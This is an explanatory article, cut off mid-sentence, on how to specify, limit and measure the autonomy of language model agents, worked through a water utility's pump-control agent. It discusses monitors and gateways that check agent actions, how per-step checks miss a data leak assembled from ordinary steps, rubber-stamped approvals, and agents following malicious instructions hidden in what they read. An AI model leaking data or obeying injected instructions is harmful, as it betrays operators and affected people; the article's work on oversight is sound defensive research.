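# Controlling the autonomy of language model agents at the level of the whole system

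## What does it mean to treat autonomy as a property of the whole system?

A language model agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and stops, an agent can run a command, read the output and then run another. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and researchers propose using them in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water systems.

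How independently an agent acts depends on the model, the tools that operators connect, the permissions they grant, the people who must approve an action and the equipment the agent controls. Treating autonomy as a property of the whole system means taking all of these into account when specifying, measuring and limiting it.

### The loop and the parts around the model

Most agents run the same loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it in four stages: the agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory with the result. The agent repeats these stages until a stopping condition is met.

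A water utility, for example, has to keep pressure within limits across a network of pumps, valves and tanks. An agent there might read the tank levels (observe), work out that evening demand will drain the north tank (reason), request a higher speed at one pump (act) and record how the pressure changed (update). Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can accumulate because each pass through these steps builds on the one before, and that some actions cannot be undone.

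The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the model in a loop, turns its text into tool calls and feeds the results back. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside itself, such as change the speed of a pump. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that the harness can also hold checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Tools and permissions determine the agent's action space, which is everything it can reach and change.

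Authors divide the system slightly differently. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists four components: model, harness, tools and environment. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, adds the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers the agent to its users. In both accounts, the agent's behaviour results from the combination of components. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has access to different data, and carries different stakes, on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

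Some experiments support this. Liu cites an early demonstration where GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of short programming problems when it answered once, and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. With the loop, it scored higher than the stronger GPT-4 answering once. The models are old and the problems were easy to check, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems. Liu also describes a newer benchmark, WildClawBench, which keeps the tasks and files the same and changes only the harness, and the results still change. Liu concludes that testing a model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent.

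### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the involvement of its user. Capability is a different thing: what the agent can do when nothing restricts it. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a narrow task. Developers can therefore choose the level of autonomy with the model, the tools and the environment already fixed. (Feng and colleagues go on to define five levels, by the role left to the user.)

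They also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example compares two agents. One has only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision. The other has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before it continues. The calculator agent has less agency and more autonomy. A rule based only on the list of tools would rank the second agent as more autonomous, and a rule based only on the amount of supervision would not account for how much more that agent could change.

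Other papers use "agency" differently. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) divides it into preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, so most of what Feng and colleagues call autonomy is one part of agency. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the word for persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it runs, with limited resources and in an incompletely specified environment. A proposal to limit "agency" would therefore restrict different things depending on which definition it used.

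Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, calls autonomy "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model may stop to ask a question, the user may approve everything or interrupt often, and the product sets the defaults. This is compatible with the view that autonomy is up to the designer if design sets what the agent is allowed to do alone and use determines what it actually does alone. Suppose a water utility requires an operator to approve each pump change, and the night operator approves every change without reading it. Nobody would be supervising the agent during that shift, even though the design document would still describe it as supervised.

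### One model in two deployments

In its first deployment at the utility, the model drafts advice. For example, it helps staff find out what would happen if they took a pump out of service. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar system, a language interface to EPANET, a standard simulator of water networks. The interface can display the code it generates so that users can check it. In the utility's deployment, bad advice can do harm only if an engineer acts on it.

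In the second deployment, the utility keeps the same model and instructions but adds one tool, which changes the setpoints (target values) of the pump controllers. The agent now acts on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

Suppose the model outputs "reduce pump 2 to 70% speed from one o'clock until four" in both deployments. In the first, the line appears on an engineer's screen, and in the second, a pump slows down. A filter that reads only this line must give the same result both times. To tell the cases apart, it would need information about the system that isn't in the output, such as which deployment it is in, what the pump feeds and whether anyone will review the change.

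Anthropic met a version of this problem when it analysed 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. It had to treat each call in isolation because it could not reliably link them into sessions. Privacy constraints kept its staff from inspecting the calls by hand, so its own model classified each one from its context. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were executed, or whether a person reviewed an action further downstream. An agent that looked autonomous in the context of a call might therefore still have had a person checking its work.

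Some engineers avoid the second deployment. *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models should not set pumps and valves directly, because they may propose physically infeasible actions or break operating limits, tend to settle on poor solutions to optimisation problems, and can be too slow for real-time control. In its design, the language model turns event schedules, weather and staff instructions into structured targets such as a demand forecast. A separate machine-learned optimiser, trained in the simulator, then sets the pumps and valves.

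They tested the design on a simulated network of 97 nodes, with a target pressure of 60 psi (pounds per square inch) and limits of 20 and 100 psi. Six-hour forecasts from the language model reduced the optimiser's pressure error by 36.8% and energy use by 71.2%. Pressure still broke the lower limit at a rate of 14.95% and the upper one at 7.57%, which is too high for any utility to run on. Taking the language model out of direct control of the pumps removes one source of bad commands, but the optimiser that replaces it needs limits of its own.

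### When every step is acceptable

Checking each step separately can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of acceptable steps. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that leaks data by reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the organisation, each of which is an ordinary step.

A similar problem occurs at the water utility when an agent told to save electricity slows the pumps a little every hour. Each reduction is small and keeps pressure above 20 psi, so a check of that change alone finds nothing wrong. But together the reductions empty the tank, and when a fire crew opens the hydrants that evening, the reserve needed to maintain pressure is gone.

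Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that tracks the agent's accumulated state: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. They used past runs to estimate how likely each state is to end in a violation within the next few steps. They collected 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office and software tasks and held back 72 for testing. A language model that judged each step alone caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs. When shown the three most recent actions, it caught only 57.9% and raised more false alarms. The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs.

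That gap probably overstates the monitor's advantage. The runs were labelled with much the same rules that supply the monitor's input, and those rules are based on the tool and the sensitivity of the file, not on what an email contains. An agent that properly removed the private details before sending could still be labelled a violator, and all 100 runs on communication tasks were labelled as violations. The test set was also small, with 38 violating runs. The logic of the examples is stronger support for tracking accumulated state than the 94.7% figure.

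### Sifakis's account of agents as engineered systems

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, sets out a general framework in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). It describes an agent by its mission, its faculties (including its authority to act), the physical and social constraints on it, and the internal conditions it needs to keep running. For the agent at the utility, the mission might be to supply water, and its authority might be permission to change setpoints. The constraints might be hydraulics and drinking-water rules, and the internal conditions might be working sensors.

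The mission has two kinds of goal. Invariant goals must hold at all times, such as keeping pressure between 20 and 100 psi. Transient goals can be completed, such as filling the north tank by six in the morning. Without invariant goals, an agent might burst a main while filling the tank. It also needs transient goals, because otherwise it might never get anything done.

Sifakis also separates the actions an agent controls from those it does not, such as a fire crew opening a hydrant. A sound plan has to preserve the invariant goals whatever the environment does, and keep the transient goals within reach. Checking only whether the next action leads directly to a dangerous state is not enough, because the agent can pass every such check and still arrive, after some outside event, at a state from which danger follows, as in the example of the emptying tank.

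He is equally doubtful about training a system with penalties for unsafe states, because the system may learn to accept a violation in exchange for a gain elsewhere. Wen and colleagues trained their optimiser with penalties for breaking the pressure limits, but it still broke them sometimes, which is consistent with his objection.

The components are unreliable too. If an agent performs ten operations, each with an independent 0.9 chance of success, and nothing detects or repairs errors, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Sifakis presents this as a simplified illustration and says that checks, retries and recovery improve the figure. Those are features of the system around the model. He thinks learned components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates that safety-critical systems require (he cites about 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour).

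Others share Sifakis's position. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, co-written with Sifakis, Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026) report that he framed autonomy and trust as system-level properties at a November summit. One of the principles in their joint statement is "Trust is engineered, not assumed."

Sifakis also makes the stronger claim that good behaviour is not enough for trust. An AI system that passes a human driving test has produced the right outputs under test conditions, but examiners cannot assume, as they can with a human candidate, that it has a model of the world and understands the rules. To trust its decisions in untested situations, he argues, one needs access to what it knows and how it uses that knowledge. Judging its conduct requires the same access, because a false statement is a lie only if the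 speaker knows it is false.

Sifakis's argument is most persuasive when he reports simulation results in which automated driving systems handled a hard scenario and then failed an easier one. Engineers usually infer that a system that handles the worst case will also handle milder ones. These results undermine that inference, which would matter just as much for pumps. A utility may not need to know whether the machine truly understands if independent equipment keeps the pressure in range. Sifakis accepts that such enforcement can be useful for safety but denies that it amounts to understanding. His remedy, an explicit knowledge base that people can inspect, is a conceptual design, and he says it would not guarantee correct knowledge or compliance.

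### Would better models supply the reliability?

Sifakis rejects the view that reasoning and reliability will come with larger models as a "technically unfounded gamble", but the evidence supports it more than he allows. Anthropic found that its coding agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) adds that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these "grow stale" as models improve, so developers can remove parts. Compounding errors are not a fixed barrier either, since ten operations in a row succeed 99% of the time if the success rate per operation rises from 0.9 to 0.999.

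However, Liu lists failures that persisted in stronger models up to early 2026, including forgetting state, mishandling credentials, repeating actions after an interruption, and following malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Models have improved since then, so some of these problems may be smaller now. Reid and colleagues raise a difficulty that is likely to last longer. Agents do best in software, where a program can check the output and errors surface quickly, and even an agent with a high success rate may not succeed consistently. Anthropic's figures also come from software, and its own model judged which tasks succeeded.

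Better models will surely make some parts of a harness unnecessary, especially those that compensate for weak memory or poor planning. Limits on authority, however, restrict what an agent's mistakes can affect. An agent that changes one setpoint an hour and is right 99.9% of the time still makes about nine wrong changes a year. A better model would make fewer, but what the utility has connected and whose approval it requires determine whether a wrong change reaches the pump or stops at an engineer's screen.

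## How can the permitted autonomy of an agent be specified?

Before a utility lets an agent change pump speeds, someone has to write down what the agent may do without asking. The shortest way is to assign the agent a level on an autonomy scale, and researchers have proposed several. Engineers of automated cars also list the conditions in which each level applies. For an agent that controls equipment, a list like this contains most of the useful detail.

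### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, from one where the user directs everything to one where the user only watches. They illustrate all five with the same agent doing the same task, helping the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent to do parts of it, such as summarising a report. The agent may offer suggestions, but it acts only when the user asks or approves. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The user and the agent plan together and work on different parts at the same time, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.

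At level 3 the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants permission for a consequential action. The user can choose beforehand which actions require permission. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who has an activity log but no control except an emergency off-switch.

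The roles carry over fairly easily to the water utility. At level 1 an engineer asks the agent to simulate a pump outage, and at level 4 the agent runs the pumps and asks before shutting one down. The controls fit less well, because a user who cannot directly take over a research report risks a bad draft, while a control room needs manual takeover at every level.

The off-switch also poses a problem, because Feng and colleagues list what happens after someone presses it as an open question. Stopping a research assistant partway through its work leaves an unfinished document, whereas stopping an agent during the evening peak leaves the utility's pumps at the speeds the agent last set, unless the utility has decided on something else in advance.

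### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues' scale also gives no procedure for choosing a level. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer one from the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval. They therefore give each agent two ratings. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) describes what the agent can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) describes what the company permits.

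| Level | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other way to limit harm |
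| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within policies that people authorised beforehand |

Reviewers assess capability first, and the result determines the highest autonomy level allowed, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at that level, considering the possible impact, whether people can undo the actions, who is accountable and what would limit the damage. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

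ExxonMobil has used the scheme on two systems. One repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent takes a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of it to other agents, which locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Each of these agents is C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues rate the combination C4 because together the agents plan how to reach a goal. The company runs it at A3, since an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data.

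The second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, where staff have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 and runs at A2, so it only advises. Nobody can check its answers against an independent record of the correct answers, and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well.

These cases show that a company can apply the scheme. They don't show that it prevents accidents, because Zheng and colleagues report the levels ExxonMobil chose but not the error rates at those levels. Zheng and colleagues also leave the most important step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, to ExxonMobil's existing questionnaire and tell other companies to use their own, so two utilities could follow the same flowchart and give the same agent different levels.

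Reversibility is harder to judge than it appears from the table. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the data system partly on the grounds that its repairs are reversible, but also warn that a bad repair can lower data quality without anyone noticing. Being able to undo an action helps only if someone finds the mistake in time. Zheng and colleagues count a change to source code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A pump setpoint is somewhere in between, because an operator can restore the old speed in seconds but can't recover the water that has left the tank in the meantime. The harm depends on the size of the change, how long it lasts and how full the tank was, and a utility can set numerical limits on all three.

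The ceiling also works badly for simple machines. A float switch that starts a pump when a tank runs low can do far less than any language model, so the table, read strictly, would let it act only when a person called it. Utilities leave such switches unattended because each switch does one predictable thing. Zheng and colleagues wrote their scheme for AI systems. They accept that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, but their ceiling allows little such freedom.

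### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions a system is designed to work in, and the system must not operate outside them. The term comes from the 2016 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. That edition uses the term in many places where the previous one used "driving mode", which covers types of driving such as merging onto an expressway. A domain can also include the place, the weather and the time of day. For example, a car's domain might be a single military base, speeds below 25 mph, or daylight.

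SAE International calls a level combined with a domain a "usage specification", for example level 4 in designated urban centres. Each feature of a car has its own usage specification. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, in the 2021 edition that SAE International published jointly with ISO, the international standards body, also assigns the level to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can have a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a level 4 feature for parking.

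The standard also covers what happens at the edge of the domain. At level 3, the car asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At level 4, it must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for instance by parking on the hard shoulder. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

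In 2023 Khlaaf, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed operational design domains for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can assess their risks without first choosing a particular use. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf's categories include the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, and the assets at stake. They are a checklist for finding hazards, and an operator would need something more specific to determine whether an agent may slow pump 2 tonight.

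Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, come closer to that. They reviewed 42 groups of studies on AI for transport and recommend that each agent have an "operational envelope", their term for an operational design domain outside vehicle automation. The envelope should state:

- the area and network that the agent covers
- the traffic and weather conditions
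- which sensors must work, and how old their data may be
- the permitted actions
- the versions of the model and tools
- when people must supervise
- what is available as a fallback
- the excluded cases

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, sketch how a system could check such a domain while the agent runs. The domain is a set of permitted states of the world, W<sub>ODD</sub>. Software estimates the current state, *ŵ*, from sensor data and returns a yes or no: either *ŵ* is in the set or the agent may not proceed. If it is, a second rule decides how much freedom the agent has there:

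*E*(*ŵ*) = (*L*, Π, *H*)

*L* is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* is how far the agent may go before a checkpoint. All three depend on *ŵ*, so permissions can shrink as conditions get worse. In one example, a care robot has three rooms to visit. The system blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way. It lets the robot use a dimly lit corridor but limits its speed there.

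The check is reliable only if the estimate *ŵ* is accurate. If a pressure sensor sticks at 60 psi, *ŵ* stays inside the domain even when the real network leaves it. A specification therefore needs conditions on the data as well as on the water, such as a maximum age for each reading and agreement between two sensors.

An agent may also be unable to judge reliably whether it has left its domain, which is a reason to make that check outside the agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email, run commands and manage files but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. They appeared to be at level 2 on a scale by Mirsky, cited in the paper, on which the ability to hand over to a person at the right moment begins at level 3. Newer models may be better at this, but a utility can compare a tank level with a limit using ordinary software and gains nothing by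 using a language model instead. Sabir and colleagues recommend a gateway that checks each action before it takes effect, and a monitor outside the agent that can reject actions and start the fallback.

### A specification for the water utility

The table below adapts Sabir and colleagues' list to the water utility's agent. The numbers are illustrative, and a real utility would calculate them with a hydraulic model of its own network.

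| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Pumps 1 and 2, which feed the north tank. The agent can send commands to nothing else. |
| Actions without approval | Read sensors and run simulations. Change a pump's speed by up to 5 percentage points, at most once an hour for each pump. Speed must stay between 60% and 90% of maximum and within 10 points of the schedule that staff have set. |
| Actions with approval | Start or stop a pump, or move its speed more than 10 points from the schedule. The operator sees the forecast pressure and tank level for the next 12 hours. No answer within 15 minutes means no. |
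| Excluded actions | Valves, chlorine dosing, alarm settings and the agent's own limits. |
| Operating conditions | Pressure between 35 and 85 psi at every monitored point, the tank at least 60% full, an operator on duty, and no fire, burst main or maintenance in the area. |
| Data conditions | Readings no more than one minute old. The tank's two level sensors agree to within 3 percentage points. |
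| Versions | Only the combination of model, harness and simulator that the utility has tested. |
| Checkpoint | After six speed changes, the agent waits until the operator has reviewed them. |
| Stopping rule | The gateway blocks all commands from the agent if a condition fails, the operator presses stop, or the agent requests two forbidden actions within an hour. |
| Fallback | A conventional controller returns the pumps to the schedule. Only an operator can let the agent resume. |

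In the earlier example, an agent slows the pumps a little every hour to save electricity. If the schedule sets pump 2 at 80%, the agent can cut the speed to 75% at six o'clock and to 70% at seven. The next cut, to 65%, would be 15 points below the schedule, so it needs approval. If only the size of each change were limited, the pump would be down to 60% by nine o'clock.

Two permitted cuts could still drain the tank on a hot evening, which is why the tank level is one of the operating conditions. Suppose the fire reserve is the bottom 50% of the tank and the level can fall by at most 5 points an hour at the permitted speeds. If the agent loses control at 60%, the conventional controller has at least two hours to reverse the fall before the level reaches the reserve. If the limit were 50%, it would have no time. A more refined version could use the idea from Bensalem and colleagues that permissions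 shrink as conditions worsen, and allow the agent to raise pump speeds but not lower them when the tank is below 70%.

The fallback differs most from the one for cars. The 2021 edition of the driving standard defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state, but if the utility's pumps stop, the tank drains and customers eventually lose pressure. The utility's safe state is therefore to keep pumping under simpler control, which has to work when the agent's operating conditions are no longer met. For example, if the two level sensors disagree, a controller that needs the tank level cannot serve as the fallback, but one that follows a fixed schedule can keep pumping until an operator finds the fault.

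Pumps suit this kind of specification because most of what the agent can change can be expressed as a number. The permitted autonomy of an office agent that may run any command on a computer is much harder to specify, since that one permission covers almost everything the computer can do. Some conditions are also hard to test. For example, a utility can require that no work order contain malicious instructions, but it has no sensor to detect them.

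### What a single level leaves out

The water agent has no single level on the scale by Feng and colleagues. The operator is roughly an observer for small speed changes, though with more control than the scale allows at level 5, and an approver for starting and stopping pumps. The agent is not allowed to operate the valves. Calling the whole agent "level 5" would overstate what it may do, and calling it "level 4" would wrongly imply that someone approves the small speed changes. The driving standard avoids this problem by giving each feature its own level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) similarly treats a checkpoint as lowering the agent's autonomy only at the step where it occurs.

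Safin and Balta, who study agents in public administration, add a second scale because the user's role does not capture how much an agent can change. This scale measures agency, which they define as what a system can perceive and affect. It runs from a model with no tools, through safe local tools and read-only access to outside sources, to changes that are easy to undo and then changes that are hard to undo. In one of their examples, an agent scans new legislation and posts summaries for staff. In another, an agent files procurement contracts from start to finish. Both agents have high autonomy because a person only monitors them, but Safin and Balta consider the first workable even under strict rules and the second the hardest kind to deploy.

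They also insist that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. Water released from a tank is still gone if an operator approved the release. Even with two scales, a 1-point change in pump speed and a 30-point change would probably get the same rating, since both use the same tool and an operator can reset both. The numerical limits still have to be specified somewhere else.

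Authors also use the same level number for different degrees of autonomy. For Feng and colleagues, a level 2 agent shares the work with its user. At ExxonMobil, an A2 agent only gives advice. On the separate A-scale of Sabir and colleagues, an A2 agent carries out limited actions itself. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses level 2 for systems that do parts of a job independently and need approval at critical points. A utility that ordered a "level 2 agent" could therefore receive a tool that writes recommendations or one that runs the utility's pumps.

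Approval is the weakest point in the role-based scale. Feng and colleagues write that if all the user has to do is approve, a level 4 agent that needs permission to earn money carries similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn it alone. In that case, under their proposal that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run, a level 4 certificate would offer little more protection than a level 5 one. The specification for the water agent is meant to make approval more meaningful by showing the operator a forecast and treating silence as refusal, but the operator can still approve without reading the forecast. SAE International acknowledges the same limitation in its driving standard, where a person who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

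Levels are still useful for coarse decisions, such as how closely a company should examine a proposed agent before anyone writes detailed limits. Nuclear and aviation regulators also use them. A list of limits and conditions is better for controlling the agent once it is running, but there is little evidence yet of how well such lists work in practice. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 42 groups of studies. In 14 of them, a system acted and then changed a later decision in response to the result, as the water agent would. Researchers had tested 13 of these systems only in interactive simulation and one under controlled conditions in the real world, and none had been through sustained routine operation.

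## How can an agent's autonomy be measured?

A specification like the one for the water agent defines what an agent may do alone. It doesn't show how independently the agent works in practice, and a utility that buys a finished agent may not get a specification at all. Researchers have tried to find out by reading the code that runs the agent, testing how much help it needs, or studying records of how people use it. These methods can give conflicting results for the same agent because each measures something different.

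### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes messages between the model, the tools and the user. Inspection takes few resources, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment because it isn't running.

One approach divides autonomy into impact (what the agent can do, and where) and oversight (how people direct and monitor it), and rates five attributes as low, middle or high. Three researchers used it to score ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and then reached a consensus.

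| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment (impact) | Isolated, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Interactions in a fixed order | No limit on the number of interactions | 3 | 0.67 |
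| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

For most attributes, the raters looked for a particular setting, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step and scores low, while one set to "never" scores high. Most applications kept AutoGen's defaults, but one, Composio, consistently ran code outside the isolated container that AutoGen provides.

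The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how much the raters agreed beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P* is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score. If three raters score an application high, high and middle, one pair out of three agrees. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share that would agree if the raters scored at random but used each level as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa across all five attributes was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

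The kappa of 0.30 for actions probably makes the raters' agreement look worse than it was. If the raters used the levels in the same proportions as the consensus, which put eight applications at high and two at middle, then *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 means that about 78% of pairs agreed. The same calculation for orchestration, where the scores were more spread out, gives about 80%. The raters may therefore have agreed almost as often on actions as on orchestration, but chance alone would have produced most of the agreement on actions because most applications were at the same level. Both kappas are rough because they are based on only ten applications.

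A search for AutoGen's settings may still miss some of the actions an agent can take, because developers can write their own tools or add a second framework. At the water utility, the tool that changes pump speeds would be one of these additions.

The human-in-the-loop score is also hard to interpret. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that work without one, yet Dream Team is at the highest level of autonomy on this attribute and GraphRAG is at the lowest. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several searches is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and they say the answer may depend on the actions involved. Even "always" does not guarantee that a person is involved, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if no one responds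 after a delay. The specification for the water agent instead treats silence as refusal.

The settings also don't show whether an operator is approving everything without reading it. When that happens, the agent's actual autonomy is higher than the configured level, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

### Inspection at a larger scale

Cihon and colleagues planned to extend their scoring to all open-source AutoGen applications and to have AI do some of the grading. Later projects have automated parts of the inspection, mostly to measure something other than autonomy. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had a language model classify 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November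 2024 to 65% in February 2026. To check the model's labels, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

These figures describe what agents could access, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever used the tool. Stein, who also worked on the AutoGen study, writes that an agent's autonomy depends on how its system is configured rather than on its tools.

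Automated inspection can be consistent and still miss things. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge how well developers had engineered 30 public agents, including whether a run could continue without limit. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed. For 12 agents, the models could not produce a rating because the evidence did not include the necessary files.

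Simple searches of a repository measure an agent's autonomy less well than reading the repository does. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a study of agents that run repeatedly without a new request, searching repositories for typical files found no goals, budgets or verifiers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then read 256 of those repositories and recorded goals in 55, budgets in 101 and verifiers in 76.

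*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes software that traces the paths by which an agent's output can trigger another round of actions, and checks whether an effective limit covers each path. This is a stricter test of orchestration than looking for a maximum number of rounds, because a program can contain such a limit without applying it to every path.

### Adding help until the agent succeeds

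Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses how the user and the agent work together. They propose an "assisted evaluation", where a person or another AI system stands by to help the agent with test tasks. The evaluator chooses a success threshold *T* and then:

1. runs the tasks without help, and rates the agent at level 5 if it reaches *T*
2. otherwise repeats them with more involvement each time, beginning with approvals and rejections (level 4) and then advice (level 3), until the agent reaches *T*
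3. uses the record of that involvement to assign a level.

An agent at level 1 needs five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down. They offer this as a sketch and report no results.

The table below illustrates this with invented results for three versions of the water agent. Each version attempts 100 simulated tasks, and *T* is 90%.

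| Version | Successes without help | With approvals and rejections | With advice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, may act alone | 72 | 84 | 93 | 3 |
| Stronger model, may act alone | 94 | – | – | 5 |
| Stronger model, must ask before starting a pump | 68 | 95 | – | 4 |

The first two versions have the same permissions, and the utility designed both to run without an operator. They are therefore equally autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition, which depends on design. But they score two levels apart on the test because one model is better at the job. This could badly mislead the utility, because "Level 3" suggests an agent that consults people, while the weaker version would run the pumps alone and make more mistakes.

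The second and third versions differ only in design, and here the test does detect the difference, because without a user nobody approves the pump starts and those tasks fail. But the final level doesn't show whether an agent needed help because its designers required it to ask or because it couldn't do the work. To find out, the evaluator would have to check the record of involvement.

The level also depends on *T*. At 80% the weaker version would move up to level 4, and at 95% the stronger one would no longer reach level 5. Chance can affect the result as well, since 94 successes in 100 tasks are consistent with a true success rate between about 88% and 97%.

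I think the confusion begins with the aim of the test.

Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure finds the minimum involvement it needs. These amounts differ when an agent could do everything alone but still checks each pump change with the operator, because it requests a lot of involvement that it doesn't need.

Other measures have the same weakness. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. For instance, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the highest level of task complexity at which it exceeds a set success rate.

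More careful scoring could help. The AI judge in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) lowers an agent's autonomy score when the user steers it unnecessarily, but not when the agent asks for essential information it had no way of knowing. Under that rule, the water agent could ask which pump is due for maintenance without losing points.

### Counting consultations

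Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, come closer to measuring autonomy separately from capability. They use the agent's task log to calculate an initiative rate (*IR*), the share of tasks that the agent created itself, and a consultation rate (*CR*), the share on which it consulted someone. The autonomy score is a weighted average:

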